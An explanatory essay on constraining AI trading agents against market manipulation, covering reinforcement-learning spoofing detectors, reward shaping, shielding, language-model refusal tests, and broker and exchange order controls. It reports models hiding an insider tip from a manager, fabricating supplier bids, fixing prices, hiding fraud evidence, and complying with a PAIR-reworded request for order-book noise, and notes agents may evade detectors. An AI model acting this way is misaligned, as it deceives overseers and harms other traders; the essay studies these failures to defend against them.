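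In experiments from 2022, Byrd tried to train an agent not to spoof, which he believed nobody had done before. The agent traded on a simulated exchange with 1,010 others. Of these, 500 submitted random bids and offers around a private valuation, and 500 traded when the price differed from their own estimate of value. The other ten were fast traders that predicted the next price move from the order book's imbalance, which made them the natural targets of a spoof. Byrd placed his agent right next to the exchange, with a delay of 33 nanoseconds, compared with 21 to 399 microseconds for the fast traders.

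He first wrote a spoofing program by hand and ran it with different settings, including an honest one, for 1,160 simulated days. He then cut each trader's record into sequences of 20 actions and trained neural networks to give each sequence a score, Θ, between 0 (no resemblance to spoofing) and 1. About 3.2% of the 2.6 million sequences came from spoofing. The network he chose raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoof in a test set of about 522,000 sequences, about 16,900 of them spoofing.

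The chosen network uses only whether each action is an order or a cancellation and whether it is on the buying or selling side. Order size alone was almost useless, and a network given only size missed 15,537 of the spoofing sequences. The pattern rule in the previous section depends heavily on size, but Byrd's score does not change if an agent makes its false bids larger.

The detector's accuracy is probably overstated. All the spoofing examples came from one hand-written program, and Byrd labelled a sequence as spoofing if that program had produced it while set to act dishonestly. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise that program rather than spoofing in general. The simulated population also has no dedicated market maker, the honest trader most likely to set off false alarms. Byrd acknowledges that his method can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises, and some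 agents may learn to evade a detector.

### Removing actions

Byrd's agents use Q-learning. For each situation, the agent keeps an estimate *Q* of the long-run reward of every action and updates it from experience. A situation consists of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent owns shares or has unfilled orders. The reward is the profit or loss when the agent sells its holding, minus a small penalty for each request to the exchange. Byrd trained each agent for ten simulated days, evaluated it on ten more, and repeated this under different random conditions.

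The restricted agent could only buy immediately, sell its holding or do nothing. It had no way to leave a bid in the book or cancel one, so it could not spoof. It earned $405 a day on average and lost money on only 5% of days.

The unconstrained agent could also place bids slightly below the current price, cancel them and replace them. Its only objective was profit, and its actions came to resemble those of the hand-written spoofer. Byrd also tested two policies that do not learn, one honest and one that spoofs, and two guided agents, which had the full list of actions but received feedback from the detector. The table gives average daily profit per trader, in dollars.

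| Byrd's trader | Detector score | Its own profit | Fast traders | Fastest trader | Value traders | Random traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 | −30 | 55 |
| Restricted agent | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 | −32 | 59 |
| Spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 | 531 | 2,261 |
| Unconstrained agent | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
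| Guided by reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 | 227 | 1,263 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 | 263 | 1,268 |

The unconstrained agent earned $61,764 with bids of 2,500 shares but $120,997 with bids of 1,500, so the profit the guided agents gave up depends on which figure is used for comparison. The unconstrained agent also had rare but catastrophic losses, probably on days when someone filled its false bids. Neither guided agent had such losses, so a firm might want the constraint for its own protection, although the lost profit is still a motive to do without it.

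Removing actions is the most dependable of Byrd's methods, because it does not rely on a detector or on what the agent learns. It suits an agent that makes occasional purchases for a long-term investor. It is useless for a market maker, whose job is to place and cancel limit orders. It also stops only manipulation that needs the removed actions. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent manipulates using only immediate purchases and sales, which the restricted agent can still make.

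### Reward shaping

Reward shaping changes the feedback from which the agent learns. When the agent closes a profitable position, Byrd multiplies the reward *r* by one minus the detector's score for the last 20 actions:

*r′* = *r* × (1 − Θ)

The spoof in the invented share earned €40. With a score of 0.9, the agent would receive a reward of only €4. Because the multiplier can shrink a profit but never turn it into a loss, the agent would go on spoofing if its honest alternatives earned less than €4.

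In a rough calculation from Byrd's averages, multiplying the unconstrained agent's profit by one minus its average score leaves about $15,100, 37 times what the restricted agent earned. If those had been the only two strategies available, the formula would have rewarded the shaped agent more for spoofing. The agent seems to have avoided most spoofing because it found a third strategy, whose profit of $19,987 falls only to about $18,500 by the same calculation. In a market without such an alternative, the formula might not have prevented spoofing.

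A designer could instead subtract a penalty, so that *r′* = *r* − λΘ. With λ set at €50, a €45 penalty would turn the spoof's €40 profit into a €5 loss, and the agent would learn to avoid it. But to set λ high enough, the designer would need to know how profitable a spoof can become, and a false alarm would reduce the reward for an honest trade by just as much.

After training, the shaped agent runs without the detector, whose effect is already in the agent's *Q* values. This makes it fast, but also means that nothing checks its orders if the market changes. Rewards can also encourage misconduct. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) models retail and manipulative behaviour, including wash trading, by rewarding simulated traders for following momentum and for turnover. A firm that rewards its agent for trading volume may encourage it to trade with itself.

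### Reranking, and why it is not refusal

Reranking leaves the reward alone and intervenes each time the agent chooses an action. Byrd's agent chooses at random, but with probabilities that favour actions with a high *Q*. This is known as a softmax: each probability is proportional to e raised to the power *Q*. Before each choice, the software adds every candidate action to the agent's recent history, asks the detector for a score, and multiplies the action's *Q* by one minus that score:

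*P*(*a*) = exp[*Q*(*a*) × (1 − Θ(*a*))] ÷ the sum of the same term over all actions

Suppose there are two actions with *Q* values of 4 and 1, and the detector gives the first a score of 0.9 and the second a score of 0. Without the detector, the agent picks the first action with a probability of e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%. With it, the 4 becomes 0.4, but the agent still picks the flagged action about 35% of the time.

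The second row of this table shows what happens if both values are negative.

| *Q* of flagged action | *Q* of other action | No detector | Θ = 0.9 | Θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 95% | 35% | 27% |
| −4 | −1 | 5% | 65% | 73% |

Even a score of 1, the highest possible, leaves a 27% chance of taking the flagged action in the first row. That score reduces the action's *Q* to zero, but e⁰ is 1, so the agent can still choose it. The effect also depends on the size of the rewards. If the flagged action had a *Q* of 40 instead of 4, a score of 0.9 would reduce it to 4, and the agent would still choose it 95% of the time.

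The second row is worse because the detector makes the flagged action more likely. Multiplying −4 by 0.1 gives −0.4, which is higher and therefore more attractive. *Q* values can be negative when the agent expects to lose money whatever it does, for example if its shares have fallen and every further request costs a little. Byrd does not report how often this happened. His agents were mostly profitable, so it may have been rare, but a firm would particularly want to restrain a losing agent.

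Subtracting a multiple of the score from *Q* would fix the sign problem, but the flagged action would keep some probability. To make the agent refuse, the designer has to set that probability to zero whenever the score passes a threshold. The agent must then always have another action available. Doing nothing and cancelling orders are both usually safe, and cancelling should stay available even when the detector flags it, for the reasons given in the previous section.

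Like the pattern rule, all these versions may detect manipulation too late. The score may not rise until the agent is considering the sale as its next order, and by then the bids may already have misled someone.

### Did the guided agents stop harming other traders?

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earn good profits without learning to spoof. He explicitly equates spoofing with a high detector score, which fell from 0.755 to 0.043 with reranking. The fast traders' average losses were also 89% lower than with the unconstrained agent.

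But those traders still lost about $84,000 a day each when the reranked agent was in the market, some 50 times the roughly $1,700 they lost with the honest policy. The gains and losses in each row of Byrd's results nearly cancel if the average for fast traders covers nine of them and the fastest is listed separately. On that reading, the ten together lost about $768,000 a day. The agent earned $21,871, or 3% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders. Byrd suggests that the slower traders benefit from spoofing because it stops the fast traders from exploiting them. That can only be part of the explanation, since the fast traders made hardly any money in the honest market. It seems more likely that the fast traders were buying from the slower ones at inflated prices.

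Several kinds of behaviour could produce the low score. The agent may spoof occasionally, because an average of 0.043 could come from a few very high scores and many near zero. It may have found a harmful pattern that the detector misses. Or it may place honest bids that are large enough to mislead the fast traders anyway, as the pension fund's might. Byrd's honest traders can't help distinguish between these explanations because neither places bids below the current price. A better comparison would be an agent that places such bids but never sells while they are in the book. One could also rerun the same simulated days without the reranked agent's bids and measure how much of the loss disappears.

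*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar lesson from language-model traders. Filters on their orders removed every alert, but the absence of alerts does not prove that an agent complies.

### Constrained optimisation

Byrd's shaping formula fixes the size of the discount in advance. Constrained optimisation instead sets a limit on misconduct and adjusts the penalty until the agent meets it. The designer chooses a cost, such as the detector's score, and a budget *d*, and the agent has to

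maximise the expected profit, subject to an expected cost of at most *d*.

A common method turns this into a single objective, profit − λ × (cost − *d*). The training program raises λ while the agent is over its budget and lowers it when the agent is under, but never below zero. If spoofing is very profitable, λ keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the profit. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty, unlike with the €50 above.

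However, the constraint usually applies to the average score, so an agent with a budget of 0.05 could commit a blatant spoof, scoring 1, in one sequence out of 20 and behave perfectly in the rest. It would profit most by saving that spoof for the most profitable moment. Byrd's reranked agent, which averages 0.043, would also satisfy this budget. A budget of zero would rule out such trade-offs in principle, but an imperfect detector gives some honest sequences a score above zero, so the agent might hardly be able to trade.

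Byrd argues that techniques like this suit immediately measurable harms, such as a robot losing its balance. Spoofing is imprecisely defined, arises from sequences of acceptable actions and is unrelated to the agent's main task. This is a fair objection to the cost measure, but it applies to any method that uses a detector, including his own.

Recent applications in finance have mostly concerned risk and investment policy, where the limits are easier to measure. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026), for example, combines learning with symbolic rules so that a portfolio agent follows its investor's mandate. It cites an earlier risk-constrained portfolio agent trained with a multiplier like λ. A mandate might limit how much of a fund the agent puts into one industry, and software can check that from the holdings alone, regardless of why the agent bought them.

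### Shielding

A shield is a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Unlike a permanently shorter menu of actions, it can block an action in one situation and allow it in another. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the technique on small grid worlds. In one, the agent must cross slippery ground to reach a goal without sliding into lava. Software computes the shield once, before training, from the smallest achievable probability of ending up in the lava. The shield blocks moves whose risk exceeds a threshold the designer sets. In another grid, an adversary chases the agent, and the software computes the shield for the adversary's most dangerous possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal while avoiding capture.

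A shield needs a formal statement of what must not happen and a model of how the world responds. The previous section's rule capping bids at five times the agent's own sell offers could serve as the statement. The shield would then block the spoofer's bid for 10,000 shares before it reached the book, however profitable it was, so the system would literally refuse the order.

Other traders' actions make this harder. Suppose the agent is offering 1,000 shares and bidding for 5,000, and someone buys 900 of the shares on offer. The agent's bids are now 50 times as large as its remaining offer, though it did nothing to change the ratio. A shield that assumed the worst, as in the grid with the adversary, would have to prevent this in advance and would allow almost no bids alongside an offer. The designer could avoid this by comparing the bids with the offer's original size, but that changes the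 rule to suit the shield, and the designer would have to check whether a spoofer could exploit the change.

The guarantee also covers only the rule as written. A shield that enforced the three-threshold rule would still miss the patient spoofer and obstruct the honest market maker. Using Byrd's detector as the rule would cover more patterns, but it would guarantee only that no action with a high score gets through.

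Finance researchers have built comparable filters for other purposes. The agent in *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) executes a large order in steps, with a hard cap on the number of shares in each. The cap is meant to prevent oversized trades when few others are trading, though it might also make some manipulation harder. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) adds a safety layer to an agent that hedges financial risk. The layer enforces constraints that have a reliable mathematical model and only monitors those with an approximate one, such as complex liquidity limits. It also has a documented fallback for the rare cases in which no trade satisfies all the constraints. By the same standard, such a layer would enforce a cap on bids but only monitor a learned spoofing score.

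*Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) comes closest to addressing this problem. According to Nandi and colleagues, it combines constrained learning with a shield that operates while the agent trades. An agent trained under constraints should rarely propose a forbidden order, and the shield can block any it does propose.

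### More learners, and actions outside the order book

Byrd's agent was the only learner in its market. Warlick, a student at Bowdoin College, has since extended the work to more advanced learning methods and to several agents learning at once. The second change may be more important. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) argues that studying algorithms in isolation is insufficient because each keeps adapting to the others. A constraint that works in Byrd's market might therefore have a different effect once the fast traders also learn.

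An agent may also influence the market through means other than orders. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) gives a reinforcement-learning trader a language model for writing social media posts. In a simulated market, the trader learned to increase its profit by slanting the sentiment of its posts. Neither Byrd's detector nor a shield on orders would catch this, because the agent's orders could look ordinary. The designer would have to apply the constraint to the posts as well.

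## Whether language-model trading agents refuse

Most developers of language models train them to decline harmful requests. A trading agent built on such a model may still agree to an explicit request to manipulate a price, or may manipulate it unasked while pursuing an ordinary goal such as selling at a good price. A record of refusing explicit requests is only weak evidence that an agent won't manipulate prices unasked, because in that case its instructions contain nothing that sounds harmful.

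Trained refusal comes with the model. An agent's owner can also add written instructions, have a second model review each proposed order, or limit the agent's tools, but many owners will do none of this. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes building a system with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system uses a language model to decide when a price is wrong, and it trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. The hydrologist has no compliance department. The only constraints on such an agent that its owner did not choose are the model's training and whatever the exchanges check.

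### One request in three wordings

Suppose a customer owns 1,000 of the invented shares and wants €10.03 for each, when an immediate sale would bring about €9.99. The spoof described earlier would get that price, and any of these instructions could lead an agent to it:

| Instruction to the agent | What the agent must know to refuse the spoof |
|---|---|
| "Bid for 10,000 at €9.99 so it looks like there's demand, and cancel when my shares have sold." | That this is spoofing |
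| "Put some visible support on the bid while I sell." | Whether the customer would be willing to buy the shares |
| "Get me a better exit price." | That a plan of its own would mislead other traders |

The first instruction includes both the plan to cancel and the reason for it, so a model that can recognize a description of spoofing can refuse without checking market data.

A bid for 10,000 shares from a customer who is selling 1,000 could be innocent, since market makers bid and offer at the same time all day. The agent can check whether the account holds enough cash for the bid and ask why the customer wants to buy more shares while selling. Most usefully, it can ask whether the customer will be content if somebody accepts the bid, and it should refuse the order if the answer is no. A yes may be a lie, but the agent can start with a much smaller bid. If the customer asks to cancel the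 bid right after the sale, the agent can treat that as a reason to refuse the next order of this kind. None of these steps help if the customer is selling through another broker.

The third wording contains no manipulative instruction for the agent to refuse, since most ways of getting a better price are lawful, such as waiting, offering the shares at €10.03 or selling them in smaller pieces. The agent instead has to reject a manipulative bid that it came up with itself. To do that, it must predict that other traders will mistake the bid for real demand and recognize that the bid isn't meant to be filled.

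A trading agent may not have a plan to examine. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a simulated market where the software carries no messages over from one decision to the next. An agent built like this could place a large bid for some vague reason, find at its next decision that its shares have sold, and cancel the bid because it no longer seems necessary. The record would look like a spoof even though the model never planned one.

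### Open requests

Nandi and colleagues asked a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to search for profitable schedules of orders in their simulated market. Their very explicit prompt spelled out how prices responded and which patterns the surveillance rules would flag. The model declined in all 240 rounds, replying that the task called for a spoofing schedule tuned to evade surveillance, and offered to help with detection instead. This is encouraging, but the researchers never reworded the prompt, so the 240 refusals are closer to one observation than to 240. The model was also asked to design a strategy for a simulator, rather than to act on a customer's instruction with a broker's order tools.

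Rewording a request may well change whether a model refuses it. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a collection of harmful requests in finance, includes versions produced with PAIR, a method in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. One version is a request for ways to create order-book "noise" by rapidly placing and cancelling orders, presented as research that will inform market safeguards. A recorded answer gives steps, beginning with placing large numbers of buy and sell orders far from the current price. The model did not refuse, though orders that far away would probably mislead few traders.

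Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Their study was not about trading, and newer models may refuse more often.

No published test appears to measure how often a current leading model with access to order tools refuses a customer's manipulative orders across different wordings. The Sonnet result comes closest, but it covers only an instruction similar to the first of the three above.

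### Profit goals that nobody has flagged

The best-known experiment on unrequested misconduct in trading dates from 2023. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-4 the role of an investment manager at a fictional firm. The agent was under pressure to perform, and a colleague told it about an unannounced merger. It could buy shares in one of the companies before reporting to its manager. Nobody told it to use the tip or to lie.

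*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports that GPT-4 made the trade and then avoided disclosing the tip. The Apollo researchers also varied the agent's general instructions, from permissive or profit-oriented to strongly discouraging, and this substantially changed how likely it was to make the trade.

Shkolnikov disputes that the experiment showed an intention to deceive, because the prompt supplied the role and the goal, and the software chose each word partly at random, so an early choice could shape everything that followed. This objection matters less for a broker than for a theory of machine deception, because the trade is illegal whether or not the software intended to deceive. The software's sensitivity to wording matters more for a broker, since customers write instructions too.

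Shkolnikov's own experiments test what two smaller, openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, report after a trade. He asked whether non-public information had reached the agent before the announcement and measured how strongly each model favoured a false answer. This preference was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not know about the tip than when she did. With negatively phrased questions, the differences shrank to 8 points and 1 point. An agent's account of its trades may therefore be least reliable when the reader has no other source.

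Insider trading is also easier to recognise than spoofing, because the tip arrives as a message and one purchase completes the offence, whereas a single action would not be enough to identify a spoof. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reuses the Apollo scenario and counts a run as misaligned if the agent commits to buying the shares, whatever it later tells its manager. A human annotator who checked 700 samples found none ambiguous.

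Nandi and colleagues examined whole sequences of orders. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 two lawful tasks, buying 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) at low cost and making a two-sided market. In many sessions, prices followed the balance of the order book, so a false order could have helped the agent. The surveillance rules raised no alerts in the 840 sessions of the buying task. In market making, every alert was a self-match, in which the agent traded with one of its own earlier orders. Sonnet did this in 10 of the 30 sessions it ran without filters or a reminder about conduct.

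A self-match has the same effect as a wash trade, but these were probably mistakes by a model that had lost track of its quotes. A tendency to refuse bad requests would not prevent them. The lack of spoofing is only partly reassuring. Each session lasted 12 minutes with one decision a minute, and the models could not reason at length before answering, so they had little opportunity to learn how other traders reacted compared with an agent that trades for weeks.

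### Misconduct in simulated businesses

Longer simulations of other kinds of business have had less reassuring results. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) has six language-model agents run the farms, roasters and retailers of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. When the two rival roasters had a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

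This is the nearest commercial equivalent of a wash trade, and it shows both failures described at the start of this section. Astra devised the scheme while pursuing a target that many real firms set. The models that accepted it agreed to an open proposal. Sonnet's refusals protected the accounts only because the scheme required a second firm. A wash trader on an exchange needs only a second account, so there may be no other agent to refuse.

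Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment in which Soltes and Jung of Harvard Business School told 20 models to maximise profit for a year in a simulated vending-machine business. They neither told the models to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade it. Models invented company policies to avoid giving refunds, and some fixed prices with competitors. Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate because the models linked it to profit in their reasoning logs.

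Newer models have since replaced those in that study, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, but the problem persists. In a later run of a similar simulation, Claude Opus 5 made a record profit while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, put 16 recent models in a scenario where hiding evidence of fraud and harm served their employer's profit. Most hid it, but some strongly resisted.

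A fabricated bid from a supplier works much like a false bid in an order book, since both are meant to make someone accept a worse price. A model that invents the first in pursuit of profit would probably consider the second at some point. However, the vending-machine scenarios don't involve trading on an order book, and they may invite misconduct more strongly than ordinary work does.

### Written instructions

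The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what not to do. *FinVault* (2026), a safety benchmark for financial agents, includes an instruction that forbids any help with market manipulation and names spoofing, layering (false orders at several prices) and wash trading. The instruction also warns against requests presented as "internal testing" or as an emergency. The agent must reject a forbidden request, pass it to a human and record it, and it has specific tools for the first two steps. These tools are useful because an agent that can only buy, sell or cancel has no proper way to object.

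This text would probably help with the first of the three wordings, and perhaps the second. It is less likely to help with the third unless the agent recognizes its own plan as spoofing. An instruction could instead describe the conduct: "Do not place an order unless you would be content to have it filled in full at the stated price." The agent can apply this to its own plans without first deciding whether they are manipulative. The instruction would also rule out some tolerated trading, such as deliberate over-ordering.

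The effect of a written rule varies between models. In Nandi and colleagues' market-making task, a one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced the number of sessions in which Sonnet traded with itself from 10 in 30 to 2 in 30, with no clear loss of business. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder. With it, Haiku completed about a fifth less two-sided trading, and its conduct did not measurably improve. Köbis and colleagues likewise found that prohibitions written for the specific task reduced dishonest behaviour but usually did not eliminate it.

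A model can also understand a rule and still break it. Luo and colleagues gave models the rules of a simulated market in every prompt, including limits on daily price moves and on short selling. About 8% of GPT-6 Astra's orders broke one of these rules, as did roughly 12% of those from Claude Fable and Kimi K3. Astra's rate was lower partly because it sent no orders in 42.5% of its sessions. Some breaches depended on account details that the prompt left out, but adding them seems to have made little difference.

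In one earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro recorded a price rise of 15.4%, well beyond the 10% limit, then tried to sell at that price and described the order as compliant. This was an error in applying the rule rather than a refusal to follow it. If models make such errors with a limit they can check by comparing two numbers, they are unlikely to be more reliable with a rule about misleading other traders.

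Other parts of the prompt can work against the rule. Astra's rejected orders rose from 3.2% with a cautious persona to 14.6% with an aggressive one, though on different price paths. Some wording can remove a constraint by accident. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, the prompt told each agent to maximise profit and added that another system handled risk checks, which lay outside its mandate. Models from every major developer then formed cartels. A trading firm might write the same sentence in good faith, as an accurate description of how it divides its work.

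### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer has no profit target, so it should be less likely to approve a manipulative order because it is profitable, but it can only detect manipulation that shows up in what it reads. FinVault uses Llama Guard 3, a small safety model that reads the agent's dialogue and labels it safe or unsafe under 14 general categories. Such a reviewer can readily catch an open request to spoof. If the customer only asks for a better exit price, the dialogue may contain nothing suspicious, and the reviewer has to look at the orders to detect spoofing.

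To detect spoofing, a model also needs market data from more than one moment. In a university project, Koduru had GPT-4 look for spoofing in single snapshots of a simulated market, and it found none.

Luo and colleagues asked newer models to decide whether a marked record belonged to a manipulation pattern, showing them up to four records before it and four after. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of manipulative records that a reviewer finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

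| Reviewer | Spoofing | Wash trading | Marking the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.6 | 66.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Fable | 83.5 | 73.4 | 67.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.9 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.9 | 69.0 | 58.5 |
| Hand-written rules | 83.4 | 76.4 | 53.1 |
| Trained statistical classifier | 100.0 | 81.3 | 100.0 |

The classifier probably scored perfectly largely because the same kind of software templates generated both its training examples and the test. Even so, the language models did no better on spoofing than a few hand-written rules, which run far faster.

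False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using these models to block orders. Half of the marked records were innocent, and judging by the overall scores, Claude Fable flagged roughly a quarter of those and Kimi about six in ten. Some innocent records were right next to another trader's manipulation, so ordinary trading would probably trigger fewer false alarms. On the other hand, the reviewers could see which orders the trader later cancelled, which a reviewer approving new orders could not.

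The agent's explanation could fill the gap, since it may reveal a plan to cancel, but it can also mislead the reviewer. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues had models review 128 orders that broke a trading or account limit. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 when it saw only the order, the rules and the state of the account, and 19 when it also saw the trader's reasoning and claims of compliance. An explicit instruction to check the order reduced the wrong approvals to 2. For the other three models, neither effect was clear. A cautious design would let the reviewer use the agent's explanation as a reason to block an order but never as a reason to approve one.

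### Permissions and speed

Limits on tools do not depend on the model's judgment. A customer who wants to sell 1,000 shares could permit the agent to sell up to that many and buy none. The agent then cannot place the false bid, whichever of the three instructions it receives. This works for a single task with one direction, but a market-making agent needs to trade on both sides. It also works only if the person who sets the permissions wants to prevent manipulation, since a customer who wants to spoof would allow both buying and selling.

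Permissions are also the fastest of the four methods, because ordinary software can check them in a fraction of a millisecond. Trained refusal adds no separate step, although a model that reasons about an order before sending it will take longer. A written instruction adds only a few words for the model to read. A reviewer adds a second model call before the order can be sent.

If the review took two seconds, the delay would hardly matter to a customer whose agent trades ten times a day. But the honest market maker in the pattern-rule example responded to a trade within 0.05 seconds. With the review, its new bid would take about 40 times as long to arrive, and the price might have moved by then. Running many reviewers at once would let the firm check more orders, but each order would still have to wait for its own review.

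Delay also gives agents a reason to skip deliberation. In Soltes and Jung's simulation, the agents paid for the text they generated, so thinking cost them money. They weighed refund requests carefully at first but came to dismiss most of them, often without review. A trading agent that loses profitable trades while it considers whether an order is misleading could develop a similar habit.

For a high-frequency trader, a language model can therefore supervise the strategy but not each order. Before release, the model can check the program's code for suspicious conditions, such as Coscia's rule of cancelling the large orders after a partial fill. While the program runs, the model can read a summary every minute and stop trading if the large bids almost never get filled. But a program that completes one spoof a second could carry out 60 between two checks, earning €2,400 at €40 each, as in the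 original example. Only a fast, simple check on each order could stop the first spoof.

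## Refusing orders at the broker and the exchange

Brokers and exchanges already run fast, simple checks on every order because American and European law requires them to. The checks are the same whether the order comes from a person, a program with fixed rules or an AI agent. But most of them exist to stop mistakes, and a spoofer's orders are usually well within the limits for an ordinary trade.

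### The checks that the law requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, introduced the main American rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It is usually called the market access rule. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks, a practice known as naked access. The SEC calculated that a faulty program with this access, sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

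Under the rule, the broker's software must reject an order that would take a customer over its credit limit, has an implausible price or size, or appears to duplicate another order. It must also reject orders in securities that the customer may not trade. This check would have stopped the insider purchase in the GPT-4 experiment if the company had been on the broker's list of restricted securities. Brokers must also look for manipulation, but the SEC treats this as surveillance after the trade and does not require it to happen immediately.

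In the EU, the corresponding rules fall under MiFID II, the main law on securities trading. Its technical standards include RTS 6, for firms that trade by algorithm, and RTS 7, for exchanges and other venues. RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires firms to limit the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must also have a kill switch that can cancel all their unfilled orders at once.

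RTS 6 requires a firm's systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a sign of disorderly trading, but it allows alerts about possible manipulation as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The hypothetical spoof can take less than a second, so even a five-second alert would come too late for the buyers.

Exchanges have similar duties under RTS 7. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the British regulator the FCA's copy of the rules, lists limits on price, value and size. Another article, reproduced by Better Regulation, adds a limit on how many orders each member can send per second and a kill switch that the exchange operates. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the exchange also sets conditions for its members' own controls and assesses compliance once a year.

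The next table applies these checks to the earlier spoof, in which the trader offers 1,000 shares at €10.03 and places a false bid for 10,000 at €9.99. The table also includes self-match prevention, which stops a trader's orders from trading with each other.

| Control | What it mainly prevents | Effect on the spoof |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Orders far from the market price | None, because the false bid is one cent below the best bid |
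| Size or value limit | Accidentally huge orders | Stops the false bid only if the limit also stops the pension fund's |
| Credit limit | Orders the customer cannot pay for | The spoofer needs credit for €99,900 |
| Duplicate check | The same order sent repeatedly by mistake | Might catch a false bid split into ten equal orders |
| Message limit | Floods of orders and cancellations | None at one spoof a second, which takes three messages |
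| Kill switch | Further trading by a faulty program | Prevents the next spoof, but also cancels the false bid, as the spoofer planned |
| Self-match prevention | Wash trades, deliberate or accidental | None, because the two orders are four cents apart |

Only the last of these directly addresses a form of manipulation. A price limit can also restrain someone marking the close, but it only caps how far a single order can push the price.

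The credit limit is less promising than it looks, because the SEC lets brokers discount orders that are unlikely to trade. Without a discount, the false bid would use up credit at its full value, since the SEC wants brokers to count all the orders a customer has entered, not just those that have traded. The SEC allows discounts because some active strategies fill only a small percentage of their orders, but a broker that looked only at past fill rates would give a spoofer like Coscia one of the largest. A broker that discounts a customer's orders should therefore also check why they so rarely trade.

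The SEC also requires the broker to control the checks itself, because a customer who controlled them would in effect be "policing itself". The same objection applies to a constraint inside an agent that the customer owns and can change. A broker's check still works if the customer removes that constraint, although the broker has less information about the purpose of the order.

### Hard and soft blocks in the Citigroup case

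On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the resulting order through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | | $58 million |
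| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks rejected any order in a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They worked as designed, but they applied to each stock separately, so they let through the $196 billion of the basket that was in orders below both limits. Citigroup's New York desk also had a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion, but the London desk did not. With that block, none of the orders would have reached the exchanges.

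London did have a soft block on baskets above $100 million, and this basket triggered it. But a data feed was down, so the warning showed only that the system could not find the total value. It was also one of 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that fit 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a second window that gave the remaining total of about $196 billion.

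The algorithm sold the shares in small pieces, which limited the damage, but an index of European shares still fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the start. One control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved by 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. The people watching the alerts didn't stop the sale either. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), one team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The trader found the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after entering it. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

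An AI agent would probably fail differently. A language model could read all 711 warnings in seconds, but it might treat them as obstacles to completing its task and override them anyway. A soft block is therefore of little use if the agent can override it without a person's approval. RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the case and a designated person has authorised it. Soft blocks on an agent's orders should also go to that person, even though this makes them as slow as hard blocks for most trades.

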